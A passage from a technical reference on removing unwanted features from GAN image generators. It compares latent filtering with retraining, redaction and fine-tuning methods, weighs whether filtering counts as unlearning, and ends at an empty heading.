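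The best direct evidence on variety and image quality comes from Issenhuth and colleagues, who compared rejection by weight with a combined method that also moves each accepted vector towards a higher weight. The table shows their results for StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of churches. "Variety", which the paper calls recall, is the share of real photographs that the generated images can roughly match.

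| Sampling | Realistic images | Variety | FID | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 62.4% | 6.91 | 11.7 |
| Reject | 63.3% | 57.7% | 6.31 | 16.2 |
| Reject, then move | 72.6% | 43.2% | 6.27 | 43.2 |

Moving the accepted vectors as well as rejecting others made more images realistic but reduced variety by another 14.5 percentage points, three times the loss from rejection alone. The FID hardly changed, because the gain in realism offset the loss of variety. This method moved every accepted vector towards the most realistic images. A blocking method would move only the flagged vectors and stop as soon as it had removed the feature, so it should lose less variety. The result still shows that pushing many vectors towards the same favoured regions can reduce variety.

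The moves also took 27 milliseconds, more than twice as long as generating the image, even though the gradients came from a small network. Hijack-GAN would take a similar amount of time. A straight move along a fixed direction takes only a few hundred multiplications.

Rejection is the best default for a user who controls only the input vector. Each rejected draw takes one inner product, so avoiding redraws saves almost no computation, and rejection doesn't create new pictures near the border. Redrawing the score works equally well where the input distribution is normal. Moving the vector is worthwhile when the user wants to keep the rest of a particular picture, as long as something checks the result. A learned weight or proxy is worth considering when a flat boundary fits the feature badly and the user already has a reliable classifier to label many thousands of images.

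## Is filtering a form of unlearning?

Panda and AP present FAST as a form of "weak unlearning" and claim that, for black-box models, filtering and weak unlearning are equivalent. Unlearning normally means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or features. A latent filter doesn't change the generator, so the claim depends only on the filtered system's outputs.

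Research on unlearning grew out of concern for privacy. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers therefore looked for ways to remove one person's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that work on generative models has since added a second goal. The first, *removal*, takes away the influence of particular training data on the model's weights. The second, *suppression*, keeps certain content out of the model's output, and a developer can achieve either goal without the other.

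### Weak unlearning compares only outputs

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined a weak form of unlearning for classifiers. Because training is partly random, the strong form requires the model's weights to follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained without the deleted data. The weak form requires this only of the outputs. Baumhauer and colleagues call it the black-box variant and introduced it because it is hard to tell how a neural network stores what it has learned.

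Panda and AP apply the same idea to generators. Suppose that a developer deletes the undesired images from the training data and trains a new generator $G_r$ from scratch. Another generator $G_u$ is an *exact weakly unlearned* model if, for every set of images $O$,

$$\Pr(G_r(z)\in O)=\Pr(G_u(z)\in O).$$

The two generators may turn the same latent vector into different pictures, as long as they make every kind of picture equally often.

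The approximate version allows two kinds of error, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $O$, both of these must hold:

$$\Pr(G_r(z)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(G_u(z)\in O)+\delta,$$

$$\Pr(G_u(z)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(G_r(z)\in O)+\delta.$$

The first error, $\varepsilon$, is relative. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, any kind of image can be at most about 10.5% more common in one model's output than in the other's. The second error, $\delta$, is a fixed allowance. If the retrained model never generates faces with hats, $\delta=0.01$ allows the unlearned model to put hats on up to 1% of its faces, and $\delta=0$ allows none.

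These definitions compare a model with one particular retrained generator. Two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical GANs, so a second retrained generator would usually fail the exact definition. Baumhauer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the retrained model as random and comparing distributions over possible training runs.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem that connects filtering to weak unlearning measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

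$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{O}\,\bigl|\ln P(O)-\ln Q(O)\bigr|.$$

The supremum, $\sup$, is the largest value over all sets of images $O$, or the limit that the values approach. Let $P_{\text{acc}}$ be the distribution of real images without the undesired feature, and let $P_{\text{filt}}$, $P_{\text{retr}}$ and $P_{\text{unl}}$ be the output distributions of the filtered system, the retrained model and an approximately unlearned model with $\delta=0$. The theorem assumes that

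$$d(P_{\text{acc}},P_{\text{retr}})\le\varepsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(P_{\text{acc}},P_{\text{filt}})\le\varepsilon_2.$$

It concludes that, for every set $O$ of acceptable images,

$$\bigl|\ln P_{\text{filt}}(O)-\ln P_{\text{unl}}(O)\bigr|\le\varepsilon+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

The proof goes from the filtered system to the unlearned model in three steps:

1. The log-probabilities of $O$ under $P_{\text{filt}}$ and $P_{\text{acc}}$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_2$, by assumption.
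2. Those under $P_{\text{acc}}$ and $P_{\text{retr}}$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_1$, also by assumption.
3. Those under $P_{\text{retr}}$ and $P_{\text{unl}}$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\delta=0$, this follows from taking logarithms in the definition of approximate weak unlearning.

By the triangle inequality, the total difference can't exceed the sum of the three. If each error is 0.1, the total is 0.3, and $e^{0.3}$ is about 1.35. An unlearned model that gives 10% of its faces grey hair would then correspond to a filtered system that gives grey hair to between 7.4% and 13.5%. (The printed proof derives only one direction of the combined bound for the first two steps, but the other follows from the same assumptions.)

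The argument is valid, but it applies to any system whose output is close to $P_{\text{acc}}$, because it uses nothing about latent vectors, thresholds or black-box access. The claim that a filter can get that close is an assumption.

Panda and AP add a corollary that for every approximate unlearning method with $\delta=0$, some filter has similarly close output, up to some extra error $\varepsilon'$, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A filter can't output images that the generator never makes, so if the unlearned model makes any, no finite $\varepsilon'$ is large enough.

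### One mistake makes the distance infinite

The acceptable distribution, $P_{\text{acc}}$, assigns zero probability to undesired images, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a filter lets through undesired images with any positive probability, its distance from $P_{\text{acc}}$ is therefore infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The distance is the same whether the filter lets through one picture of a hat in a million or there is no filter.

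The theorem can therefore apply only to filters with perfect recall. None of the filters that Panda and AP tested had perfect recall, and even the best missed about 1% of bangs. A measured recall of 1 would not prove perfect recall either, because no finite test can show that the probability of a miss is exactly zero.

False rejections cause the same problem. A latent filter is a fixed rule, so if it wrongly blocks an acceptable face, it does so every time, unless a different latent vector that passes the filter gives the same picture. The filtered system then assigns zero probability to a set of acceptable faces that has positive probability under $P_{\text{acc}}$, and the distance is again infinite. The theorem therefore requires a filter that makes essentially no mistakes of either kind.

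A perfect filter would probably fail too, because the generator makes each picture from far fewer numbers than the picture contains. Its possible outputs therefore form a very thin slice of all possible images, and most real photographs are not exactly on it. The set of images that the generator cannot make then has positive probability under $P_{\text{acc}}$ and zero probability under $P_{\text{filt}}$, so the distance is infinite whatever the filter does. A retrained GAN has the same problem with the other assumption.

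Another limitation of the theorem is that its conclusion covers only sets of acceptable images. It doesn't bound how often undesired images appear, which is what a user of a filter most wants to know. This doesn't matter under the theorem's strict assumptions, because neither system makes any undesired images.

If the theorem's assumptions were also restricted to acceptable images, leaks would no longer make the distance infinite. But the distance would then leave out undesired images, so even a system with no filter could satisfy the assumptions. Suppose that 10% of a generator's faces have hats and its other faces match $P_{\text{acc}}$ perfectly. Every set of acceptable faces has 0.9 times its target probability, so the restricted distance is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. If only 2.1% of the faces have hats, the distance is about 0.021.

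### What a theorem with measured errors would need

A more useful theorem would compare probabilities directly instead of their logarithms. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the largest differences in probability, over all sets of images, between the filtered and acceptable distributions, the acceptable and retrained distributions, and the retrained and unlearned distributions. The same triangle inequality gives

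$$\bigl|P_{\text{filt}}(O)-P_{\text{unl}}(O)\bigr|\le a+b+c$$

for every set $O$, including the undesired set. A small leak now adds a small error.

Part of $a$ comes from the filter's own mistakes, which make its output differ from $p^*$, the generator's distribution restricted to acceptable images, defined in the first part of this reference. If $\ell$ is the undesired share of delivered images, $f$ is the false-rejection rate, and every latent vector gives a different picture, the largest difference in probability between the two distributions is the larger of $\ell$ and $f$. For the best bangs filter in the original latent space, the estimates were roughly 0.003 for $\ell$ and 0.22 to 0.25 for $f$, so false rejections contribute far more to the bound than leaks do.

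The rest of $a$ is the gap between $p^*$ and the distribution of real acceptable images. A black-box user can't measure this gap, because the training data are hidden. Measured over all possible sets of images, the gap is also likely to be close to its maximum of 1, again because few photographs are on the generator's slice. A practical theorem should therefore compare only a stated list of image properties that a classifier can count in both collections, such as hats, glasses, age and gender. The guarantee would be narrower but checkable.

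A measurement of leakage must also specify how customers get their images. Feng and colleagues define a *target risk*, the average probability of undesired content over ordinary requests, and a *robust target risk*, the highest average over a declared family of altered requests. For a GAN without a prompt, the target risk is $\ell$ if the judge of the images makes no mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that this risk is below 0.1%, a user would have to check about 3,000 delivered images and find no undesired ones.

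The robust risk depends on whether customers can control the latent vector. A customer who can choose the vector, or just the seed that generates it, can keep resubmitting one that leaks, so a single leak raises the worst-case risk to 100%. If the provider draws every vector at random and keeps the seed secret, the worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk.

### Deleting the data may not stop the output

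All of these definitions take the retrained model as the ideal. Kong and Chaudhuri show why this can be a mistake by distinguishing *deletion*, which aims to reproduce a model retrained without certain data, from *redaction*, which aims for a model that never produces certain outputs.

Their example uses numbers instead of images. They draw 80 samples from a standard normal distribution and treat every value above 1.5 or below -1.5 as undesired. They delete those samples and fit a new normal distribution to the rest. The new curve is narrower, but its tails still reach well into the undesired region.

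With an unlimited number of samples, the size of the remaining tails can be calculated exactly. After deletion, the data have variance

$$\sigma^2=1-\frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{2\Phi(c)-1},$$

where $c=1.5$ is the cutoff, $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. This gives a variance of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.74. The cutoff is therefore 2.02 standard deviations from the centre of the new curve, compared with 1.5 for the old one. The share of values beyond it falls from 13.4% to about 4.3%, but not to zero.

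The refitted model also distorts the distribution of acceptable values. Compared with the original distribution restricted to acceptable values, it produces values near 0 about 17% too often and values near 1.4 only about half as often as it should. A filter that discards every draw beyond 1.5 reproduces the restricted distribution exactly.

In this example, weak unlearning and successful blocking require different things. The retrained model produces undesired values 4.3% of the time, so an exact weakly unlearned model would have to do the same, and the perfect filter would not qualify as unlearning. The theorem can't connect weak unlearning to blocking either, because the retrained model's undesired outputs make its distance from the acceptable distribution infinite.

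The example is deliberately simple: a normal distribution has only two adjustable numbers and can't leave a gap where the data have one. A large generator is much more flexible, so retraining on bare-headed portraits might remove nearly all the hats. But generative models are useful because they produce things that were not in their training data. Bogen and colleagues explain that a model trained without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still produce something resembling him from what it learned elsewhere. Similarly, a language model could still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

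Deciding what to delete is also hard. Removing only the copyrighted images might leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would be more effective but would damage much else. Bogen and colleagues therefore question the usual description of retraining as the "gold standard" for unlearning.

The retrained-model standard fails completely for blurred faces and other artefacts that never appeared in the training data. With nothing to delete, "retraining without the undesired data" means training again on the same data. If the second run turned out the same as the first, the original generator would already count as unlearned by the definitions of weak unlearning, even though it still produces blurred faces. For blocking images, $p^*$ is a better standard than a retrained model because $p^*$ contains no undesired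 images by definition.

### Suppression or removal?

Panda and AP argue that filtering is the practical alternative for outsiders, who can't apply ordinary unlearning methods. A definition of unlearning based on outputs suits these outsiders because they can observe only outputs. The definition also suits the portrait company, whose client will never see the generator's weights and only wants portraits without hats.

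However, a definition based on outputs also accepts systems that have forgotten nothing. Baumhauer and colleagues describe how a dishonest company could satisfy their weak definition by training a new model without the deleted data and showing customers only that model's outputs, while keeping the old model. They conclude that the weak definition is suitable only when the party applying it acts in good faith.

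A latent filter is less deceptive but has the same structure, since the complete original generator remains behind it. Baumhauer and colleagues' method for classifiers also starts as a filter. It multiplies the classifier's scores by a matrix that drops the deleted class and spreads the predictions for its images over the other classes. But the classifier's last layer is also a matrix, so its owner can multiply the two, store only the result, and delete the original layer. FAST has no such step, so even a provider could only apply the filter when it draws latent vectors.

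Baumhauer and colleagues also tested their method against the definition by training neural networks to distinguish its outputs from those of retrained models. On CIFAR-10, for images of the deleted class, the networks' advantage over guessing was between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on the size of the classifier. When the method simply cut off the deleted class's score, the advantage was between 0.29 and 0.63. The FAST experiments include no such test, because their reference images came from the original generator, not a retrained one. They provide evidence about suppression, but no direct evidence that the output resembles that of a retrained GAN.

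Others define unlearning in a way that excludes filters. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines approximate unlearning as fine-tuning a model until its outputs resemble those of a retrained one. This definition uses the same test of success as Panda and AP but requires a change to the weights. The paper also contrasts unlearning with filters, which people can often bypass.

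Feng and colleagues take a position between these two. Their survey counts controls on a model's inputs and outputs as one family of unlearning methods. Part of that family multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{-\eta s}$, where $s$ is a score for undesired content and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If $s$ is 1 for undesired images and 0 for all others, increasing $\eta$ brings the result ever closer to $p^*$, the output of a perfect filter. Their objection is to claiming too much for such methods. When users can reach a model only through an interface, Feng and colleagues want them to say which of three claims they are making:

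- **Deployment-time suppression.** Undesired content is rarer in the delivered output.
- **Robust access control.** People who deliberately try to get the content through the interface also fail.
- **Distributional removal.** The model itself no longer produces the content.

They would accept a claim that the model no longer contains the content only if attempts to recover it had failed. Such attempts include searching for prompts that bring it back, adding small trained modules, and training the model a little further.

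A latent filter can support the first claim if someone measures the leakage, but whether it can support the second depends on the interface. The filter in the earlier example left bangs in 0.9% of delivered images, so a customer who kept requesting random faces would get one with bangs about once in every 110 pictures. If the interface let customers set the seed, that customer could then reproduce the picture and tell others how to do it.

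No recovery test is needed to reject the third claim, because anyone who runs the generator without the filter gets the undesired feature at its original rate. "Weak unlearning" is therefore a defensible label for a perfect filter when retraining would remove the feature. For the filters in the experiments, "suppression" is more accurate and less likely to make a client think that the model has changed.

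### Privacy requests and content control

Whether filtering is called unlearning matters most when a person asks a company to delete her data. Suppose a woman learns that a generator's training set included her photographs and sends the portrait company a deletion request. The company could try to filter out faces that resemble hers, but the provider would still have her photographs and a model trained on them. Bogen and colleagues note that such a request may have nothing to do with outputs. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required the removal of training data. They also say that researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as data, but that this reading is still debated.

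A filter could even require the company to store more information about her. The company would have to collect generated pictures that look like her and keep a feature direction computed from them. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so the whole system still contains information about him even if the generator doesn't. FAST's experiments covered digit classes, bangs and hats, so they give no evidence that a few marked pictures are enough to block one person's face.

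Removal alone might not give her what she wants either. A generator retrained without her photographs could still produce a similar face from what it had learned about other people. Bogen and colleagues give a related example in which someone prompts a retrained model with public facts about a person, such as her address and demographic details. The model may then produce sensitive information about her health, based on what it learned from similar people. Someone who wants her data deleted and no lookalikes in the output may need the provider to remove the data and block the images, and the portrait company can help only with the blocking.

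For content control, outputs usually matter more than weights. A client who wants no hats has no reason to care whether the generator could still make one, as long as the filter stays in place and customers can't bypass it. A good filter may then serve the client better than retraining, after which some images could still show hats. The company should tell the client what share of delivered images still show hats, how it measured that share, and whether customers can choose latent vectors or seeds, because a statement that the model has "unlearned" hats would leave out all of this.

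There are exceptions. Bogen and colleagues think removal may be necessary when the training data contain illegal images, although it would still not guarantee safe outputs. Copyright is difficult for a different reason. Infringement can depend on whether two works are "substantially similar", which no program can reliably judge for every work. A company therefore could not measure how often its filter misses an infringing picture as reliably as it could measure how often the filter misses a hat.

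## What is gained and lost compared with retraining or fine-tuning?

A provider that holds its generator's weights can block a feature by training a new generator on cleaned data, or by fine-tuning the existing one until it stops making the unwanted images. The provider then doesn't need to run a filter, and every copy of the changed model includes the block. But these methods all require the weights, and some also require the original training data, so the portrait company couldn't use any of them without its provider's help.

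### Retraining on cleaned data

The most obvious approach is to delete every training image that shows the unwanted feature and train a new generator on the rest. Someone has to label the whole collection first, and the training is slow. Moon and colleagues needed about three days on eight GPUs to train a Progressive GAN this way on CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ. They cite six days and 14 hours, also on eight GPUs, for training a StyleGAN on FFHQ, a collection of high-resolution face photographs.

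Deleting whole images from the training data also removes everything else they show. Of the 202,599 photographs in CelebA, 33,441 show people with beards. A provider that deleted them would lose a sixth of its data, nearly all of it pictures of men.

Retraining doesn't always remove an unwanted feature from the output either. *Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) retrained StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ without the photographs that showed a given feature. Hats appeared 98.7% less often than in the original generator's output, but bangs appeared only 84.5% less often, baldness 72.1% and eyeglasses 58.6%.

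Errors by the classifier that counted the features may explain part of this. Suppose it found eyeglasses on 5% of the original faces but wrongly detects them on 2% of faces without them. A generator that never produced eyeglasses would then appear to have removed only 60% of them. Photographs that showed a feature but lacked its label could also have stayed in the cleaned data.

### Redaction: treating undesired images as fakes

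Kong and Chaudhuri continue training an existing GAN but change what the discriminator learns. Its real examples are the acceptable training images only, and its fakes are a mixture of generated images and examples of the undesired ones:

$$p_{\text{fake}}=\lambda\,p_G+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{undesired}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, a fifth of the examples labelled fake are undesired images. The discriminator therefore learns to score hats as fake however realistic they look, and training pushes the generator towards images that score as real. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the best possible generator under this objective reproduces the distribution of real images outside the undesired set.

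The proof allows for label smoothing, in which the discriminator is trained to output scores such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Smoothing made a large difference in some runs. In one test on MNIST, the redacted generator made two zeros in 50,000 pictures with smoothing and 103 without it.

The undesired examples can come from a fixed collection or from generated images that fail a validity test. Alternatively, a classifier can guide the discriminator directly. The three versions performed similarly. The table shows results for the version with the fixed collection, using DC-GANs originally trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). STL-10 contains colour photographs three times as wide and three times as high as those in CIFAR-10.

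| Training data | Class removed | Share before | Share after | Extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Zeros | 11% | 0.008% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Aeroplanes | 13% | 0.75% | 30 |
| STL-10 | Aeroplanes | 6.2% | 0.09% | 40 |

Kong and Chaudhuri's extra training took between 4% and 20% as many epochs as the original training. They don't report hours, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they also updated the generator once per batch of images instead of five times, so the extra training probably took an even smaller share of the original time.

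Image quality stayed reasonably good. On MNIST, the Inception Score, which rewards clear and varied images, fell from 7.82 to 7.20. Its highest possible value also falls from 10 to 9 when one of the ten digits disappears, so the drop isn't clear evidence of worse images. Stricter removal does reduce image quality, however. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 0.8 in the classifier version cut the share of aeroplanes from 4.3% to 1.3% but raised FID from 26.9 to 33.7.

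Kong and Chaudhuri also compared redaction with 200 epochs of retraining on CIFAR-10 after deleting a class and similar images. Deer made up 16.8% of the original generator's output, 10.1% after retraining, and 1.6% after redaction with the classifier version. A generator trained without deer images may still make brown, four-legged blurs that the classifier labels as deer, and retraining does not discourage them.

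The advantage over retraining doesn't depend on using the same classifier to guide redaction and measure the result. A generator redacted that way could have learned to get past the classifier without really avoiding deer, but the fixed-collection version, which trained without the classifier, left only 1.75% deer.

Redaction also works on artefacts. Kong and Chaudhuri used it against images that a classifier couldn't confidently assign to one class. On CIFAR-10, the share of these ambiguous images fell from 2.28% to 1.67%. FID improved from 36.2 to 26.6, though some of that improvement may come from the 30 additional epochs of training. The training data contained no such images, so a provider could not have deleted any.

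### Feature unlearning: training a copy on shifted vectors

Moon and colleagues build a latent intervention into the generator's weights. They make a copy of the generator and train it to match a target picture for each latent vector:

$$\text{target}(z)=\begin{cases}G(z) & \text{if } s(z)<T,\\ G(z') & \text{if } s(z)\ge T,\end{cases}$$

where $z'$ is the vector after a shift back along the feature direction. The first case teaches the copy to leave bare-headed portraits as they are.

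The method requires the generator's weights, because the copy starts from them, but not the discriminator or the training data. Changing a face generator took about ten minutes on four GPUs, while retraining the Progressive GAN took more than 800 times as much GPU time.

The training loss uses the original model's pictures but not its gradients, so an outsider who can choose latent vectors could train a new network on the same targets. But this would amount to extracting the provider's model, and would take far more queries than marking a few dozen pictures.

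For bangs and beards, Moon and colleagues compared their copies with generators trained on CelebA without the images that had the feature. One of the models was a Very Deep VAE, a variational autoencoder with many layers of latent variables.

| Generator and feature | Original | Feature unlearning | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bangs | 6.74% | 0.42% | 0.49% |
| Progressive GAN, beards | 3.02% | 1.01% | 0.98% |
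| Very Deep VAE, bangs | 3.36% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| Very Deep VAE, beards | 7.22% | 2.41% | 1.09% |

Feature unlearning roughly matched the models trained on cleaned data in three of the four cases, but in the fourth it left more than twice as many beards in the VAE's output. Moon and colleagues write in the main text that they trained these comparison models from scratch, but in the appendix that they continued training the existing generator. If the appendix is correct, the comparison models were fine-tuned and may retain more of what the original learned.

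On StyleGAN with FFHQ, feature unlearning reduced the share of generated images with bangs from 4.48% to 0.26% and the share with beards from 21.96% to 1.37%. FID rose from 20.97 to 25.88 for bangs and from 20.93 to 25.12 for beards. Some rise is unavoidable because FID was measured against the full training set, which includes bangs and beards. For bangs on the Progressive GAN, FID rose from 48.05 to 49.82 with feature unlearning and to 51.37 with cleaned data. StyleGAN has no such comparison because FFHQ lacks the labels needed to clean the data. It is therefore hard to say how much of StyleGAN's rise in FID reflects worse images.

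People noticed little loss of quality after Moon and colleagues removed glasses from StyleGAN. Each of 13 participants compared 50 pairs of unrelated faces, one from the original generator and one from the changed generator. On average, they preferred each generator's face in 15.2 pairs and saw no clear difference in the other 19.6. Participants who compared faces made from the same latent vector did notice changes in features other than glasses.

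The participants also counted glasses in 500 faces drawn at random from the two generators. They found an average of 47.9 among the original generator's faces and 3.2 among the changed generator's. If each generator supplied half the faces, these are rates of 19% and 1.3%. The classifier's rates were 6.16% and 0.19%, so it probably missed most of the glasses. Both methods still show a reduction of more than 90%, so the relative change is more trustworthy than the percentages.

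The strength of removal is adjustable. For bangs on the Progressive GAN, Moon and colleagues varied the weight given to removing the feature relative to preserving other images. Raising this weight from 1 to 5 reduced bangs from 5.36% to 0.01%, while FID rose from 48.41 to 50.57.

### Adapt-then-Unlearn: moving the weights away from the feature

Tiwary and colleagues look for a direction in the space of weights instead of latent space. Their method, Adapt-then-Unlearn, has two stages:

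1. **Adapt.** Fine-tune a copy of the generator on the undesired samples until it makes only undesired images. Call its weights $\theta_N$. Because there may be only tens or hundreds of samples, a penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most to the original generator.
2. **Unlearn.** Return to the original generator and fine-tune it on the acceptable samples, with an extra term in the loss that keeps its weights $\theta$ away from $\theta_N$.

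In most of their tests, the best extra term was

$$L_{\text{repulsion}}=\exp\bigl(-\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_N\rVert^2\bigr).$$

This term is largest when the weights equal $\theta_N$ and fades as they move away. This is an advantage over the simpler $-\lVert\theta-\theta_N\rVert^2$, which rewards distance without limit and pushes harder as the weights move further.

The method uses the weights of both the generator and the discriminator, but no training data. In the experiments, a classifier sorted 1,000 generated images into undesired and acceptable ones. The table compares the method's results on StyleGAN2 with those of retraining. "Reduction" means the fall in the number of undesired images among 15,000 random ones. The original generator had an FID of 5.3.

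| Feature | Reduction, Adapt-then-Unlearn | Reduction, retraining | FID, Adapt-then-Unlearn | FID, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 90.5% | 84.5% | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Hats | 94.4% | 98.7% | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Baldness | 94.0% | 72.1% | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 93.6% | 58.6% | 9.7 | 6.5 |

Adapt-then-Unlearn removed more of each of three features than retraining did, but its images were further from the real photographs in every case. The same classifier selected the training samples and counted the features afterward, so the generator could have learned to avoid anything the classifier mislabeled as eyeglasses, for example. The larger reductions therefore don't necessarily mean that it removed more actual eyeglasses.

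Both stages of Adapt-then-Unlearn contribute. Without the repulsion term, fine-tuning on acceptable samples reduced hats by 84.7%, about ten percentage points less than the full method. Tiwary and colleagues also tried extending the line from $\theta_N$ through the original weights, without further training on acceptable samples. This reduced eyeglasses by 92.8% but raised FID to 23.7. It also changed correlated features more than Adapt-then-Unlearn did. For example, removing bangs increased the share of men.

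Larger categories were sometimes harder to remove. With a generator trained on animal faces, Adapt-then-Unlearn reduced images of cats by 95.8% but images of dogs by only 79.2%. If a third of the faces generated before unlearning were dogs, about 7% would still be dogs afterward.

Access to the training data mainly improved image quality. When Tiwary and colleagues used labelled photographs instead of generated samples, the reduction in bangs stayed at about 90%, while FID fell from 11.2 to 10.0.

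### How do these results compare with a latent filter?

A filter's recall overstates its reduction, because the filter also discards acceptable images, which raises the share of undesired ones among those that remain. If a filter has recall $r$ and rejects a share $R$ of all samples, the reduction in the delivered output is

$$1-\frac{1-r}{1-R}.$$

For bangs, FAST had a recall of 0.93 and, by the earlier estimate, rejected about a quarter of all faces. The reduction is therefore $1-0.07/0.75$, or roughly 90% given the uncertainty about how common bangs were.

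The table applies this conversion to FAST's original-space filters. The face results come from StyleGAN2 generators trained on CelebA-HQ, and the digit results from DC-GANs trained on MNIST. The redaction figure comes from a test by Tiwary and colleagues.

| Feature | Latent filter, estimated | Redaction | Adapt-then-Unlearn | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 90% | | 90% | 84% |
| Hats | 76% | | 94% | 99% |
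| Digit 8 | 51% | 97% | 99% | |

This is about the closest comparison these papers allow. Panda and AP also co-authored *Adapt then Unlearn*, and both papers report identical classifier accuracies. The generators may still have differed, and nobody ran the methods side by side. As described earlier, it is also unclear which latent space the filter used for the bangs result. On digits, where the latent space is clear, changing the weights worked far better.

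The FID scores are not comparable. Panda and AP measured the distance from the generator's own acceptable images, Tiwary and colleagues from real photographs without the feature, and Moon and colleagues from all the training photographs. So FAST's score of 2.31 for bangs doesn't mean it is better than a fine-tuned generator with a score of 11.2.

Moon and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because they measured how well their latent test identified bangs before using it to retrain the Progressive GAN. The test's AUC was 0.89. If scores for faces with and without bangs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a filter with its threshold midway between the two average scores would catch 81% of faces with bangs and reject 19% of other faces. The share of faces with bangs among the images it let through would be 1.7%, down from 6.74% without the filter. The fine-tuned copy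 reached 0.42%, and the filter would have to reject about 60% of acceptable faces to match it.

The copy evidently removed bangs for many vectors that the latent test missed. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a copy trained to remove bangs on one side of the threshold may also have removed them just across it. If the code used the printed formula for the shift, the training targets may also have been further from the boundary than intended. Whatever the cause, a latent direction can work better for producing training examples than for filtering.

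### The trade-offs

The reductions in the next table come from different generators, features and classifiers, so the ranges show how much results varied but can't be used to rank the methods.

| | Latent filter | Retraining | Redaction | Feature unlearning | Adapt-then-Unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Latent vectors | Training data | Training data, generator and discriminator | Generator weights | Generator and discriminator weights |
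| **Examples** | 40 marked images in FAST | Labels for the whole collection | A collection, test or classifier | 500 to 5,000 sorted images | About 1,000 sorted images |
| **Set-up after marking** | Seconds, without an inverter | Days on several GPUs for faces | 4% to 20% of the original epochs | 40 GPU-minutes for faces | Two rounds of fine-tuning |
| **Extra cost per image** | One inner product per draw | None | None | None | None |
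| **Reduction in undesired images** | Almost none to 90% | 40% to over 99% | 67% to over 99% | 67% to 97% | 79% to 99% |
| **Effect on acceptable images** | Discards some, leaves the rest unchanged | Loses what the deleted images also showed | Lower quality with stricter removal | Other features sometimes change | FID for faces rises by 4 to 6 |
| **Reversal** | Switch it off | Restore old weights | Restore old weights | Restore old weights | Restore old weights |
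| **Several features** | Rejections add up | One run can cover them all | Two combinations at once in tests | One at a time in tests | One at a time in tests |
| **New model version** | Test again, probably mark again | Reuse the cleaned data | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

A filter in the generator's input space takes almost no computation, so a provider wouldn't save much by changing the weights instead. The inverter variant of FAST wastes more because it has to generate a picture before it can reject it. If it rejects a quarter of faces and each takes 11.7 milliseconds to generate, the wasted work comes to 3.9 milliseconds per delivered picture. At that rate, the waste would equal 40 GPU-minutes of feature unlearning after about 600,000 delivered pictures. This assumes similar hardware and ignores the inverter's running time.

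Filtering and fine-tuning also harm acceptable output in different ways. A filter may reject most of the faces in some group, but it never alters a picture. Fine-tuning may alter acceptable faces, although the generator still makes an image from every latent vector. A client who has already approved particular portraits would find alteration more troublesome than rejection, since the same vectors might no longer reproduce those portraits exactly.

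#### Several features at once

Each additional latent filter rejects more pictures. If the feature directions are perpendicular in the input space, the projection scores are independent, so the share of samples that passes every filter is the product of the shares that pass each one. With five filters that each reject 25% of samples, only 24% would pass all five. Drawing extra samples to replace the rejected ones would take little computation, but the remaining faces could be much less varied.

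Changing the weights avoids these rejections. Kong and Chaudhuri used redaction on CelebA to remove two combinations at once, black hair in a blurred picture and brown hair with eyeglasses. Together, these appeared in 83 of 50,000 images (0.166%) from the original model. After five epochs with the fixed-collection version, they appeared in 19 (0.038%). Removing one combination after the other left 30. Because both combinations were already rare, this is weak evidence about removing several common features.

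Different clients may also want to forbid different features, such as hats, glasses, or both. A provider can store each client's directions and thresholds separately, which takes only 513 numbers per feature for a generator with 512 inputs. Changing the weights instead would require a separate copy of the generator for each set of forbidden features.

#### When the provider updates its model

A feature direction is specific to one generator. If the provider trains a new generator from scratch, the same latent vector will generally produce an unrelated picture, and the old filter will do no better than discarding samples at random. In the input space, the rejection rate depends only on the threshold, so it would stay the same and the failure wouldn't show up in it.

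Users can detect changes to the model by storing a few latent vectors with their pictures and regenerating the pictures regularly. If the pictures change, users should test the filter again on newly marked images. The direction may still be usable after a light update. In examples from Kong and Chaudhuri, the same latent vector gives broadly similar pictures before and after redaction, even though the class has changed.

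Weight changes don't carry over to a newly trained generator either, so the provider must repeat the fine-tuning and may have to collect new examples. Cleaning the training data has a longer-lasting effect, because every later generator trained on that data is also trained without the deleted images.

### Who controls the block?

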